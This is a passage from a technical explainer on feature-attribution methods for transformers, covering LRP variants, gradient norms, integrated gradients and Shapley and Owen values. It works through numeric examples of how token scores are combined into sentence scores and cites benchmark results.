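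Ali and colleagues compared the sum of the scores with the output score on film-review sentences and handwritten digits. The two were close with the repair, and they attribute the remaining gaps to bias terms. Without the repair, the sums for the digits were almost anticorrelated with the output. Arras and colleagues add that early implementations used the ordinary gradient for the activation functions in the feedforward blocks, which also loses part of the total unless the function is a ReLU.

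To test the token ranking, Ali and colleagues started from a text of "unknown" tokens and restored the real ones, highest score first, measuring the average probability of the correct class as they went. On the film-review sentences, plain gradient × input scored 0.847. Fixing only attention raised this to 0.855, fixing only normalisation raised it to 0.907, and fixing both raised it to 0.908. Nearly all of the improvement came from fixing the normalisation layers.

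However, if attention weights are treated as constants, a token receives relevance only for what attention copies from it, not for directing attention to other tokens. If the word "not" mainly makes the model attend to the adjective after it, CP-LRP assigns the relevance for that effect to the adjective. The scores still add up to the right total, but they leave out one way that words affect each other.

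### AttnLRP

AttnLRP sends relevance through the attention weights as well. When a layer multiplies two numbers, each factor gets half of the product's relevance. Achtibat and colleagues show that this is the Shapley value of a product with a baseline of zero, and it conserves the total. The half that goes to the attention weights then has to pass back through the softmax. If si is the i-th output of the softmax and Ri its relevance, the attention score qi gets

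qi · (Ri − si · ΣRj)

where the sum runs over all the softmax outputs.

This rule is gradient × input for the softmax, and it doesn't conserve total relevance. Suppose the attention scores are 2 and 0, so the weights are 0.88 and 0.12, and the first weight has a relevance of 1. The scores receive about 0.24 and 0, and the remaining 0.76 is lost. Achtibat and colleagues defend this by noting that a softmax over N scores outputs 1/N for each even when every score is 0. They regard this as a hidden bias term that should absorb some of the relevance. They also count whatever a bias absorbs as preserved, because the original LRP treats each bias as an extra neuron. AttnLRP conserves total relevance under that definition, but its token scores still don't add up to the logit.

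Forcing all the relevance back to the attention scores can be much worse. Some earlier variants of LRP did this by sharing the softmax's hidden bias equally among its inputs. An attention score of exactly 0 could then receive relevance, and the next step back divided that relevance by almost 0. For one question about an article on Mount Everest, this produced relevances of up to about 10^15, while those from AttnLRP and CP-LRP stayed between −4 and 4. The heatmaps looked like random noise, even though the rule was designed to conserve the total exactly.

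AttnLRP did better than CP-LRP on Meta's Llama 2 language model in tests that delete tokens in order of their scores. The measure is the gap between deleting the least relevant tokens first and deleting the most relevant first, so higher is better. AttnLRP scored 2.50 on film reviews and 10.93 on predicting the next word on Wikipedia, while CP-LRP scored 1.72 and 7.85. Integrated gradients scored 1.23 and 4.05, but with only 20 steps, whereas other researchers needed about 500 for similar models. The comparison may therefore understate how well integrated gradients can do.

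### ALTI-Logit

ALTI-Logit, from Ferrando and colleagues, breaks down the logit by following the additions in the forward pass. A transformer's final vector at the last position is the sum of the embedding there and the outputs of the attention and feedforward blocks at that position. Multiplying each part of this sum by the output matrix gives one term of the logit per part, apart from bias terms. If the attention weights and normalising factors are held constant, each attention term splits further into one term per position.

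After the first layer, each position contains a mixture of tokens, so ALTI-Logit also estimates how much of each mixture came from each token. Suppose positions 2 and 3 contribute 10 and 4 to the logit, and the word "upon" makes up half of position 2 and a quarter of position 3. Then "upon" gets 10/2 + 4/4 = 6.

ALTI-Logit leaves out a larger part of the logit than the LRP variants do, because it doesn't attribute the feedforward blocks' contributions to any token. Ferrando and colleagues themselves show that the omitted part matters. In GPT-2, one feedforward neuron raises the logit of "movie" relative to "movies" after "this". The word "this" presumably activates the neuron, but ALTI-Logit assigns the neuron's effect to the feedforward block.

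| Method | Attention weights | What the token scores leave out |
|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | constant | shares of bias terms |
| AttnLRP | get half of each product | shares of bias terms and the softmax's hidden bias |
| ALTI-Logit | constant | everything the feedforward blocks add, bias terms, and the direct effect of the final position's embedding |

Relevance can also be lost through position embeddings, which encode each token's place in the text. Some transformers add them to the token embeddings. Suppose one entry in the combined embedding is 4, with 3 from the token and 1 from the position. If its relevance is 8, the basic rule gives 6 to the token and 2 to the position. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) prove in *Revisiting LRP* that discarding the position's share violates conservation. Ali and colleagues avoided this in their conservation test by treating the combined embedding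 as the input.

Bakish and colleagues add rules for the share of relevance that belongs to position, including for models such as Llama that encode position inside the attention blocks. However, their final token score sums only the positive contributions, so the published scores generally don't add up to the total relevance, even if the rules conserve it.

Every new component has required another rule. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) tries to reduce this work by defining rules for individual operations in the graph that differentiation software records, rather than for whole layers. This makes LRP easier to apply to a new architecture, but someone still has to choose a rule for each operation, and the choice affects the scores.

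### A test with known answers

Subject-verb agreement provides a way to compare these methods without deleting anything. In "The keys to the old cabinet are", the verb is plural because of "keys", so a good explanation of why a model prefers "are" to "is" should highlight "keys". Arras and colleagues built a benchmark of about 29,000 such examples from natural text, using a parser to find the subject of each verb. The output score was the logit of the correct verb form minus the logit of the wrong one, and they evaluated the methods only on examples that the model got right.

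They used four measures. One asks whether the subject is among the two tokens with the highest scores. Another, the mean reciprocal rank, gives 1 if the subject comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, 1/3 if it comes third, and so on. The remaining two measure how much of the total positive score falls on the subject, and how often a score's sign shows correctly whether a token belongs to it. The mean reciprocal ranks were:

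| Method | BERT base | BERT large | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | – | – | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| LRP (constant attention weights) | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| AttnLRP | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Gradient | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Gradient × input | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
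| Random scores | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

(ALTI-Logit has no version for BERT, which places its normalisation layers differently.)

No method is best on every model. AttnLRP is clearly best on Llama and ALTI-Logit on GPT-2, and Arras and colleagues can't explain why, since the models have mostly similar components. Gradient × input does no better than random on GPT-2 small, which fits the argument about normalisation layers. The plain gradient does well on BERT although it isn't designed to divide the output score, so a method can find the right token without being complete.

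The measure of how the positive score is distributed matters more for anyone who plans to add scores up. In the best result, LRP on GPT-2 XL, only 41% of the positive score falls on the subject. For BERT base, the best figure is 26%. The rest is spread over other tokens, and a sum over a sentence or phrase would include it. Also, none of the three methods that divide the logit did better than chance at giving positive scores to the subject and zero or negative scores to everything else.

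The benchmark assumes that the model relies on the subject alone, but in real sentences other words can carry the same information. A model that reads "many people have" could use "many" instead of "people", and an attribution method that correctly showed this would lose points. Scores also depend on the labels. Ferrando and colleagues ran a similar test that treated the first subject in each sentence as the right answer, even when it belonged to a different verb. They got about 0.60 for ALTI-Logit on GPT-2 small, whereas the corrected labels give 0.81.

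### LRP and leave-one-out

Leave-one-out needs an extra run of the model for every token, while LRP needs only one forward and one backward pass. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) examines whether LRP could replace leave-one-out, and finds that it often can't.

Part of their argument concerns implementation invariance, the requirement that two networks that always produce the same output should get the same attributions. Gradients meet this requirement because they depend only on the function, but layer-by-layer rules can fail it. For example, a network can compute the product 2·3·4 = 24 as (2·3)·4 or as 2·(3·4). If each multiplication splits its relevance equally between its two inputs, the first order gives 2, 3 and 4 scores of 6, 6 and 12, and the second gives them 12, 6 and 6.

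The three-token function 2·x1 + 6·x1·x2·x3 has the same problem. The halving rule gives its tokens either 3.5, 1.5 and 3 or 5, 1.5 and 1.5, depending on which multiplication comes first. Both sets of scores sum to 8, so a completeness check would not reveal the difference. If the network multiplied all three numbers at once, AttnLRP's rule would split the interaction equally and return the Shapley values of 4, 2 and 2. You et al. suggest something similar, treating larger parts of an attention block as one unit.

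They also tested this on a small image classifier whose attention has no softmax, so the order of the multiplications can change without affecting the output. AttnLRP's scores for the two orders had a correlation of 0.79. Integrated gradients' scores were identical, as an implementation-invariant method's should be. But they had a correlation of −0.37 with leave-one-out, so implementation invariance doesn't guarantee agreement with leave-one-out. In an ordinary transformer, the softmax sits between the two multiplications and prevents this reordering, so the experiment shows a weakness in the rule but doesn't measure the size of any error in language models.

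The rest of their argument concerns the softmax. When all the attention scores are large but similar, the weights are nearly equal and the gradient says little about what would happen if a token disappeared. You and colleagues therefore compared AttnLRP with CP-LRP, which sends nothing through the softmax, on BERT models that classify film reviews. The correlations with leave-one-out scores were:

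| Method | SST (single sentences) | IMDB (full reviews) |
|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 |

(Attention rollout multiplies the attention weights of successive layers.)

You et al. conclude that the softmax rule is a major source of error. The results on single sentences support this, and switching the rule off helped most in the middle and later layers. The results on full reviews barely support it, since the two methods differ by only 0.01. The comparison also changes two things at once, because CP-LRP skips the softmax and gives the values all of each product's relevance instead of half.

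All of this assumes that leave-one-out scores are correct, which is debatable. When tokens interact, these scores generally don't add up to the output score, so a method that divides the output score among tokens should sometimes disagree with them. Masking a token may also produce inputs unlike the training data, as You et al. acknowledge. In Ferrando et al.'s grammar tests, scores from deleting tokens matched the linguistic evidence less well than ALTI-Logit scores did.

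You and colleagues' results give a more direct reason for doubt. They also removed tokens cumulatively, in order of their scores, and measured the gap between starting with the least relevant and starting with the most relevant. On the full reviews, the gap was 3.14 for leave-one-out, 6.36 for AttnLRP and 6.75 for CP-LRP. On single sentences the three were close, at 0.78, 0.83 and 0.79. Leave-one-out scores are exact for the removal of one token but a poor guide to removing many, probably because a long review often contains several words that express the same opinion, and removing any one of them changes little.

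## Adding scores: from embedding dimensions to tokens to sentences

Gradients, integrated gradients and LRP score every embedding dimension. The smaller version of BERT uses 768 dimensions per token, so a 200-token review gets 153,600 scores. Software reduces these to 200 token scores, and may then combine those into word scores and sentence scores. Adding is the simplest way to combine scores at every level, but the meaning of the sum depends on what the scores measure.

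### From embedding dimensions to tokens

Suppose a token has two embedding dimensions, with scores of 3 and −3. The common reductions give very different token scores:

| Reduction | Result for (3, −3) | Keeps the sign? | Keeps completeness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Mean | 0 | Yes | No, it divides the total by the number of dimensions |
| L1 norm (sum of absolute values) | 6 | No | No |
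| L2 norm (square root of the sum of squares) | 4.24 | No | No |
| Squared L2 norm | 18 | No | No |

If the two numbers are contribution scores, 0 is the right answer because one dimension raised the output by 3 and the other lowered it by 3, so the token made no net difference. The mean ranks tokens in the same order as the sum because every token has the same number of dimensions.

If the numbers are derivatives, their sum is the rate at which the output changes when both dimensions increase by the same amount. There is no reason to care about that direction in particular. In this example, the output doesn't change in that direction, although it changes strongly when one dimension rises and the other falls. The L2 norm is the fastest rate of change per unit of distance that the embedding moves. The L1 norm is the fastest rate when each dimension may move by up to one unit. Both are reasonable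 sensitivity scores for the whole token.

The sum of bare derivatives also depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. A network could store its embeddings in rotated form and reverse the rotation in its first layer without changing any output. A 45-degree rotation can turn a gradient of (3, −3) into (4.24, 0), which changes the sum from 0 to 4.24 and the L1 norm from 6 to 4.24 but leaves the L2 norm the same. The summed scores from gradient × input and integrated gradients don't change either, because the embedding and the gradient rotate together, which preserves their dot product.

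### Finding planted words

Researchers have used all of these reductions, often without comparing them. According to Zafar and colleagues, a 2020 comparison by Atanasova and colleagues found that gradient-based methods performed best on text classifiers. Later work that took the mean of the gradient cited the same comparison. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) tested whether the choice of reduction matters.

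In one test of attribution methods, researchers planted artificial tokens that determined the label in three datasets of film reviews and online comments. In the simplest version, one token meant "positive" and another "negative". In the harder versions, the label depended on whether two tokens appeared together, or on their order. Models trained on this data classified almost every planted example correctly, while models trained on the original data got half of them right, which is chance. The models trained on the planted data must therefore have relied on the planted tokens, so a good attribution method should rank those tokens first.

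The table gives the lowest and highest precision across nine combinations of dataset and planted rule. Precision is the share of the one or two top-ranked tokens that were planted. The LSTM is an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time.

| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.34–0.46 | 0.20–0.60 |
| Gradient × input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–1.00 |
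| Integrated gradients, placeholder token as baseline | 0.47–0.99 | 0.71–1.00 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 0.59–1.00 | 0.66–1.00 |

On BERT, replacing the mean with the L2 norm turned one of the worst methods into the best, although the gradients were the same. To find all the planted tokens in the online comments, a user would have to read the top one or two tokens when ranked by L2 norm, but the top 43 to 74 when ranked by mean. Bastings and colleagues think the mean also explains why another team that used it to look for single planted tokens found only 12% to 13% of them.

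On BERT, the L2 norm beat integrated gradients, even though integrated gradients is complete and the L2 norm isn't. On the LSTM, the order was mostly reversed. With two planted tokens, the L2 norm had a precision of about 0.5, which is what a method gets if it finds only one of them. This kind of test measures only how a method ranks tokens, so it can't show whether the method divides the output score correctly. Each result comes from a single training run.

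One result suggests that the software's attributions may not have been complete even where they should be in theory. With a zero baseline, integrated gradients on BERT had the same precision as gradient × input in all nine tests, whether it used 100 steps or 1,000. BERT's first normalisation layer may explain this, because it would undo most of the shrinking of the embeddings along the path. Almost all of the change in the output would then happen very close to zero, where few or none of the steps fall.

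More recent results are less favourable to gradient norms. In the subject-verb test of Arras and colleagues, the better of the L1 norm and the squared L2 norm ranked the subject among the top two tokens in 78% of sentences for BERT base, as often as AttnLRP did. For Llama 3.2 1B it did so in only 28% of sentences, barely above the 24% for random scores, while AttnLRP reached 88%. The advice to prefer gradient norms therefore seems to hold for BERT but not for language models in general.

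Norms do very badly on the same test's measure of signs. They are almost never 0, so every token counts as part of the subject, which is correct for only 4% of tokens on BERT.

### Joining the pieces of a word

When a tokenizer splits a word into pieces, software has to combine their scores. If a word has two pieces with one derivative each, 3 and 4, the software can score the pieces separately and add the results, or treat the word as one longer vector, (3, 4).

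| Norm | Pieces scored separately, then added | Word as one vector |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 3 + 4 = 7 | 7 |
| L2 | 3 + 4 = 7 | 5 |
| Squared L2 | 9 + 16 = 25 | 25 |

The L1 norm and the squared L2 norm give a word the same score whether they are computed for each token and added up, or computed once over the whole word. Arras and colleagues count this as an advantage, since the scores of small units add up to the score of a larger one. The ordinary L2 norm, which did so well on BERT, lacks this property, and adding it up favours words split into many tokens. A rare word split into ten tokens, each with a single derivative of 1, would get 10, while a common word with a single derivative of 4 would get 4. Treated as one vector, the rare word would get only 3.16. Adding the squares first and taking the root at the end gives the L2 norm of the whole word.

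Contribution scores can be summed without this difficulty, but the totals can still depend on the tokenizer. In the running example, the output score is 2·x1 + 6·x1·x2·x3, with tokens 1 and 2 in sentence A and token 3 in sentence B. Integrated gradients gives the tokens 4, 2 and 2. Suppose the tokenizer splits token 3 into two pieces and the interaction requires both. Four features then share the 6, and each gets 1.5. Sentence A's total falls from 6 to 5 and sentence B's rises from 2 to 3, although the text and the output are the same. Shapley values for the tokens change in the same way. Because tokenizers tend to split rare words into more pieces, a sentence full of them may receive more of an interaction than an equally important sentence of common words.

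### Which methods extend to sentences?

A sentence's summed score is the sum of its tokens' attributions. Zafar and colleagues use this score with SHAP and integrated gradients. They claim that the only gradient-based methods that can be used to score sentences are those whose attributions add up to the output score, such as integrated gradients and LRP. They list the extension to other gradient-based methods as future work.

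The claim is too strong. L1 norms of gradients don't add up to the output score, but their sum over a sentence is the fastest rate at which the output could change if every embedding number in the sentence could move by up to one unit. Squared L2 norms add up to the square of the fastest rate per unit of distance. In the running example, the derivatives are 8, 6 and 6, so the L1 scores are 14 for sentence A and 6 for sentence B. Comparing these scores is a valid way to tell which sentence the output is more sensitive to.

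The scores are not shares of the output, which is only 8. Arras and colleagues also note that gradients explain the derivatives of the logit, not the logit itself. So the claim holds only if a sentence score must measure contribution rather than sensitivity. On a heatmap, a sentence with a summed gradient norm of 14 may support the classification, oppose it, or do both, because the norms of opposing words add up instead of cancelling.

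### Sum or mean?

Some tools add the token scores in a sentence and others average them. At the level of embedding dimensions the choice doesn't affect the ranking, but sentences differ in length. Compare two sentences whose tokens all have equal scores:

| Sentence | Tokens | Score per token | Sum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 40 | 0.02 | 0.8 | 0.02 |
| Short | 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The long sentence contributed more in total, but the short one contributed more per token. Whether to use the sum or the mean depends on the question. Explaining where the output score came from requires the sum, because only sums preserve the total. Someone with time to read only 20 tokens of a long document would do better to start with sentences that have a high mean.

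Summing makes the ranking depend on where sentences end. If the writer had split the long sentence into two halves, each would score 0.4, and the short sentence would rank first. Averaging dilutes a sentence's score when some of its tokens contribute nothing. Adding 15 such tokens to the short sentence would lower its mean from 0.1 to 0.025 without changing its total contribution.

Errors also affect sums and means differently. If every token score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.05, the error of a sum grows with the square root of the number of tokens, to about 0.32 for the long sentence and 0.11 for the short one. The error of a mean shrinks by the same factor, to about 0.008 and 0.022. Long sentences will therefore turn up by chance at both ends of a ranking by sum, and short sentences at both ends of a ranking by mean.

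The case for the mean is stronger for gradient norms than for contribution scores. A norm is never negative, so even an irrelevant token can only raise the sentence's sum. With contribution scores, irrelevant tokens should get scores near 0, and small errors in opposite directions partly cancel. A tool that shows sums could also show the sentence's length, so readers could work out the mean.

### Why integrated gradients can be added

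The case for adding token scores is stronger with integrated gradients. The sum equals the score the method would give the sentence if the sentence were one feature, as long as all its tokens move from the baseline to the input along the same straight line.

To prove this, let tA be a number that controls the whole of sentence A. At tA = 0 every embedding number in the sentence has its baseline value, at tA = 1 it has its actual value, and in between it is

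x′i + tA·(xi − x′i)

Let tB do the same for sentence B, and let h(tA, tB) be the resulting output score. The function h has two features, one for each sentence. By the chain rule,

∂h/∂tA = Σ (xi − x′i) · ∂f/∂xi

where the sum runs over all the embedding numbers in sentence A. Integrated gradients scores sentence A by setting tA and tB both to α and integrating this derivative from 0 to 1. But when both equal α, every embedding number is at x′i + α(xi − x′i), which is the line that the method follows for tokens. Integrating the right side one term at a time therefore gives the scores of sentence A's embedding numbers, and the score for the sentence is their sum.

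In the running example, moving tokens 1 and 2 together turns the output score into

h(tA, tB) = 2·tA + 6·tA²·tB

The derivative for sentence A is 2 + 12·tA·tB, or 2 + 12α² on the line, which averages 6. The derivative for sentence B is 6·tA², or 6α² on the line, which averages 2. Adding the token scores of 4, 2 and 2 within each sentence also gives 6 and 2.

The proof holds for any grouping, whether of the embedding dimensions of a token, the pieces of a word or the sentences of a paragraph. This is the best argument for using the plain sum at every level, because taking a norm at any level breaks the equality.

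Zafar and colleagues justify adding scores by appealing to completeness and an assumption that features are independent. The proof for integrated gradients needs neither. The equality holds even for gradient × input, which isn't complete here. Its token scores of 8, 6 and 6 add up to 14 for one sentence and 6 for the other, which match the derivatives of h at the input.

The equality between a sentence's summed score and the score it would get as a single feature requires a common path. If the path first brings in all of sentence A and then sentence B, the sentences score 2 and 6 instead of 6 and 2. Shapley values have no general equality of this kind, so the two scores can differ.

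The equality also doesn't mean that deleting sentence A lowers the output by 6. Deleting A lowers it by 8, from 8 to 0, and deleting sentence B lowers it by 6, from 8 to 2.

### When sums predict the effect of removal

Ancona, Ceolini and colleagues (2018), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for deep neural networks*, define a property called Sensitivity-n, where n is the number of features in a group. An attribution satisfies Sensitivity-n if, for every group of n features, their scores add up to the drop in the output when the whole group is removed.

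For groups of one, this means that every score must equal the leave-one-out score. For the group of all features, it is completeness. The three tokens show how the sizes in between compare:

| Group size | Drops in the output | Scores that match them | Sum of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8, 6 and 6 for tokens 1, 2 and 3 | 8, 6 and 6 | 20 |
| 2 | 8 for tokens 1 and 2, 8 for 1 and 3, 6 for 2 and 3 | 5, 3 and 3 | 11 |
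| 3 | 8 for all three | any that add up to 8 | 8 |

A list of scores can satisfy the equations for any one group size, but not for two sizes at once. With more tokens, it may not be possible to satisfy them for even one size. For example, ten tokens have 252 groups of five, so ten scores would have to satisfy 252 equations.

Scores can predict the removal of every possible group only if the model is additive. To see why, let v(T) be the output score when just the features in T are present, and suppose the scores are right for every group. Removing everything outside T then lowers the output by the sum of the scores outside T:

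v(all) − v(T) = sum of the scores outside T

Removing all the features gives

v(all) − v(∅) = sum of all the scores

Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves

v(T) − v(∅) = sum of the scores inside T

So the output for any set of features is a constant plus one fixed amount for each feature present, with no interactions. Conversely, if the output has this form, the fixed amounts are scores that predict the effect of removing any set of features. The model doesn't have to be linear. For example, x1² + e^(x2) is additive because each feature's effect doesn't depend on the other feature, though neither effect is linear.

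If the scores only need to predict the effect of removing whole sentences, tokens may interact within a sentence but not across sentences. When the output is one function of sentence A plus another function of sentence B, integrated gradients gives each sentence a summed score equal to the change in its own function, so these scores predict every removal of whole sentences. In the running example, the interaction of 6 is between the two sentences, so the summed scores don't predict every such removal.

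### Soft local completeness

No scores can satisfy all of these equations for a model with interactions, but a method can search for the scores that come closest. *Soft Local Completeness* (Haddad, Barkan and colleagues, 2025) proposed this for image classifiers. Because a useless heatmap can still satisfy completeness for the whole image, the method searches for scores that are approximately complete in many parts of the image at once.

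The method blacks out random patches of the image and runs the classifier on what remains. The response is the probability of the class for this partly blacked-out image, minus its probability for an all-black image. If the scores of the visible pixels add up to the response, the visible part satisfies local completeness. The difference between the two is the completeness gap:

gap = response − sum of the scores of the visible pixels

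Haddad and colleagues illustrate the idea with a photograph of an owl. The response is 0.8 for the full image and stays at 0.8 when different parts of the background are blacked out. If scores can't be negative, local completeness holds for every version only if the whole 0.8 goes to the strip visible in all of them, which contains the owl.

An exact solution rarely exists for real images, so the method adjusts the scores to make the gaps small. For each of 1,000 masks, it divides the squared gap by the number of visible pixels, then it minimises the average of these values in 500 steps. Two further terms favour heatmaps with few high scores and with similar scores for neighbouring pixels. The method runs the classifier once for each mask and doesn't need its gradients.

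Without the two extra terms, this is a weighted regression of the model's responses on which pixels are visible, so it is closely related to LIME and KernelSHAP. The main difference from KernelSHAP is that the scores don't have to add up to the total for the full input. For the three tokens, using each of the seven non-empty subsets once, the best-fitting scores are 2.5, 0.5 and 0.5, which add up to 3.5 rather than 8. The sum of the scores is 4.5 too low for the full text and 0.5 to 1 too high for every other subset, because the interaction appears in only one of the seven.

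The total can also be too high. The supplement to *Soft Local Completeness* (2025) describes an image with two copies of the same bird. The response is more than 0.99 for the whole image and also for either half, so the scores in each half should add up to about 1, but so should the scores in the whole image. A regression on just these three versions, again without the extra terms, would give each half 0.75, or 1.5 in total. The published heatmap highlights both birds, which seems more useful than picking one, but its scores are not shares of the output.

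Haddad and colleagues compared the method with 14 others on four measures. The first is the average class probability while pixels are revealed in order of their scores, minus the average while they are deleted in the same order. The second tracks the classifier's accuracy as a blurred image is sharpened, starting with the highest-scoring areas. The third uses drawings of birds with removable parts, such as the beak and the tail. The fourth compares the heatmap with outlines of the object that people drew. Higher is better in every row.

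| Test and network | Soft local completeness | Best other method | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion minus deletion, DenseNet | 51.4 | 46.7 | 32.9 |
| Insertion minus deletion, small vision transformer | 54.0 | 42.0 | – |
| Sharpening a blurred image, DenseNet | 77.8 | 78.9 | 61.3 |
| Birds with removable parts, ResNet | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Birds with removable parts, vision transformer | 0.88 | 0.87 | – |
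| Overlap with the object's outline, ResNet | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.48 |

The method does best where the test most resembles its own procedure. It learns from images with blacked-out patches, and the insertion and deletion tests also black out pixels. When the tests blur pixels instead, its lead disappears on DenseNet and is small on the bird drawings. Another version scores even higher, 56.4 on the first test, but it uses that same test to pick the best heatmap for each image. The poor result on outlines is less concerning because, as Haddad and colleagues point out, a classifier may rely on only part of an object, in which case a correct heatmap shouldn't fill the outline.

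The completeness gap accounts for most of the method's performance. In the supplement, removing both extra terms for the small vision transformer lowered the insertion-minus-deletion result only from 54.2 to 51.6. The number of masks had a larger effect, with the result rising from 22.5 with 10 masks to 42.1 with 100 and 53.3 with 1,000. When the optimisation used only the total for the whole image, the heatmap was mostly noise.

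None of these experiments used text. According to the supplement, language models are left to future work and the method would probably need adapting. The regression would be easy to apply to text, since it needs only the output scores for partly masked inputs. The preference for similar neighbouring scores would be harder to apply, because a decisive word often stands next to words that contribute nothing. Text also has no obvious equivalent of a black image, so the choice of baseline would matter as much as it does for Shapley values.

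In text, whole sentences are the natural counterpart of random patches. Masking sentences instead of tokens would make the method very similar to sentence-level LIME, which already exists. The method might not need random masks. A ten-sentence text has 1,024 subsets of sentences, about the number of masks the method uses for a single image, so software could run the model on all of them.

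## Treating the sentence as one feature

The direct sentence score treats each sentence, rather than each token, as a feature that is kept or removed whole. Any method that works by removing features then applies unchanged. Naudot and colleagues prove that the grouped versions of the Shapley value, the Banzhaf value and the leave-one-out score satisfy the same axioms as the originals, so direct Shapley scores are complete.

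The direct score also takes far fewer runs of the model. Exact Shapley values need one run for each subset of features, and M sentences have only 2^M subsets, compared with 2^T for T tokens. For a text of 200 tokens in ten sentences, that means 1,024 runs instead of about 10^60. Longer texts still require sampling, since an average reasoning trace in Bogdan and colleagues' collection has 144 sentences and therefore about 10^43 subsets.

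### Different scores for the same two sentences

In the running example, the output score is 2·x1 + 6·x1·x2·x3, with tokens 1 and 2 in sentence A and token 3 in sentence B. Four of the eight subsets of tokens keep the sentences whole. The output is 0 with neither sentence, 2 with A alone, 0 with B alone and 8 with both. If A comes first, A adds 2 and B adds 6. If B comes first, B adds 0 and A adds 8. The averages over the two orders are 5 for A and 3 for B. Chen, Chen and Ye (2024) call these averages group Shapley values in *Why Groups Matter*.

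| Sentence score | A | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output with this sentence alone | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Leave-one-out (drop when the sentence goes) | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| Direct Shapley | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Summed Shapley | 6 | 2 | 8 |

The first row leaves out the interaction and leave-one-out counts it twice, so neither row's scores add up to 8. With two sentences, the direct Shapley score is the average of these two rows.

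The last two rows are both complete but give different scores. Both assign sentence A the 2 that token 1 adds by itself, and they differ only in how they divide the 6. The summed score splits it equally among the three tokens involved, two of which are in A, so A gets 4 and B gets 2. The direct score splits it equally between the two sentences, so each gets 3.

The same holds for any text. If a set of tokens T interacts, sentence A's share of the interaction is

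- |T ∩ A| / |T| for the summed score, where T ∩ A is the set of those tokens in A
- 1/m for the direct score, where m is the number of sentences that contain tokens from T

The second share follows because the Shapley value divides an interaction equally among the features involved. If tokens are added and removed as whole sentences, the interaction appears only when all m sentences are present, so it becomes an interaction among m features. If an interaction involves nine tokens of a long sentence and one token of a short one, the long sentence gets 90% of it in the summed score and 50% in the direct score.

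The two scores can agree even when one sentence's effect depends on the other. Suppose the output is 6·x1·x3, with x1 in one sentence and x3 in the other. Both methods give each sentence 3, but removing either sentence lowers the output by the full 6. The restaurant prompt could easily be like this if one word about the menu and one about the customer together determine the answer.

### Which division is better?

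The direct score doesn't depend on how the text inside a sentence is encoded, which is one argument for using it. In the previous section, splitting token 3 into two pieces changed the summed scores from 6 and 2 to 5 and 3. The direct scores are 5 and 3 both before and after the split, because the split doesn't change the output with each sentence present or absent.

Chen and colleagues make the same argument with a credit-scoring model. Its features are the number of payments overdue by less than three months, the number overdue by more, and the applicant's income. For an applicant with values of 0, 40 and 20, either the longer overdue payments or the income is enough to raise the output from about 0 to about 1. Shapley values give each of these features 1/2 and the shorter overdue payments 0, so the summed score for payments is 1/2. Suppose the lender instead replaces the number of shorter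 overdue payments with the total number overdue, and adjusts the model so that its predictions stay the same. The values become 40, 40 and 20, and any one of them is enough to raise the output. Each feature gets 1/3, so the summed score for payments rises to 2/3, while the direct score remains 1/2.

Integrated gradients also gives the payment group the same summed score under both systems, because the change of features is linear. Splitting a token in two changed the integrated-gradients totals in the previous section because that change isn't linear.

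The direct score has a similar weakness, because it depends on where sentences end. If the writer puts a full stop between tokens 1 and 2, the interaction involves three sentences instead of two. The two halves of A then score 4 and 2, for a total of 6, and B falls from 3 to 2. Naudot and colleagues warn that changing the partition (the way the text is divided into groups) changes the game, so scores from different partitions aren't directly comparable. If a developer edits a prompt and moves a sentence boundary, they can't conclude from a change in the direct scores that the model's behaviour has changed.

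I think the direct score is usually the better choice for sentences, because readers can see sentence boundaries but usually not token boundaries. But someone who wants to know which words mattered still needs scores for parts of the sentence.

### The Owen value

The Owen value, which the game theorist Guillermo Owen proposed in the 1970s, gives token scores that add up to the direct sentence score. It first divides the output among the sentences and then divides each sentence's share among its tokens.

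It works like the Shapley value but allows only orders in which the tokens of each sentence arrive consecutively. Four of the six orders in the running example qualify. The other two, 1, 3, 2 and 2, 3, 1, put sentence B's token between the two tokens of sentence A.

| Order of arrival | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
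| 3, 2, 1 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | **3.5** | **1.5** | **3** |

The scores are complete because the scores for each order are complete. The scores of tokens 1 and 2 add up to 5, the direct score of sentence A, and token 3 gets a score of 3, the same as sentence B.

The disadvantage is that tokens 2 and 3 play identical roles in the function but score 1.5 and 3. Token 3 scores higher only because it doesn't split its sentence's part of the interaction with another token. This violates symmetry, the only classical axiom in Naudot and colleagues' survey that they list the Owen value as failing. In a heatmap of Owen values, a word in a short sentence can look more important than an equally important word in a long one.

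Computing exact Owen values for ten sentences of 20 tokens each still takes about five billion model runs, because the method combines every subset of one sentence's tokens with every subset of the other sentences. Software reduces the number of runs by nesting the groups. *ShapBPT* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Partition Explainer in the SHAP package does this for images. It splits the image into two rectangles and keeps halving each piece, which produces a binary tree. At each branch, it averages a piece's effect with its sibling present and with its sibling absent.

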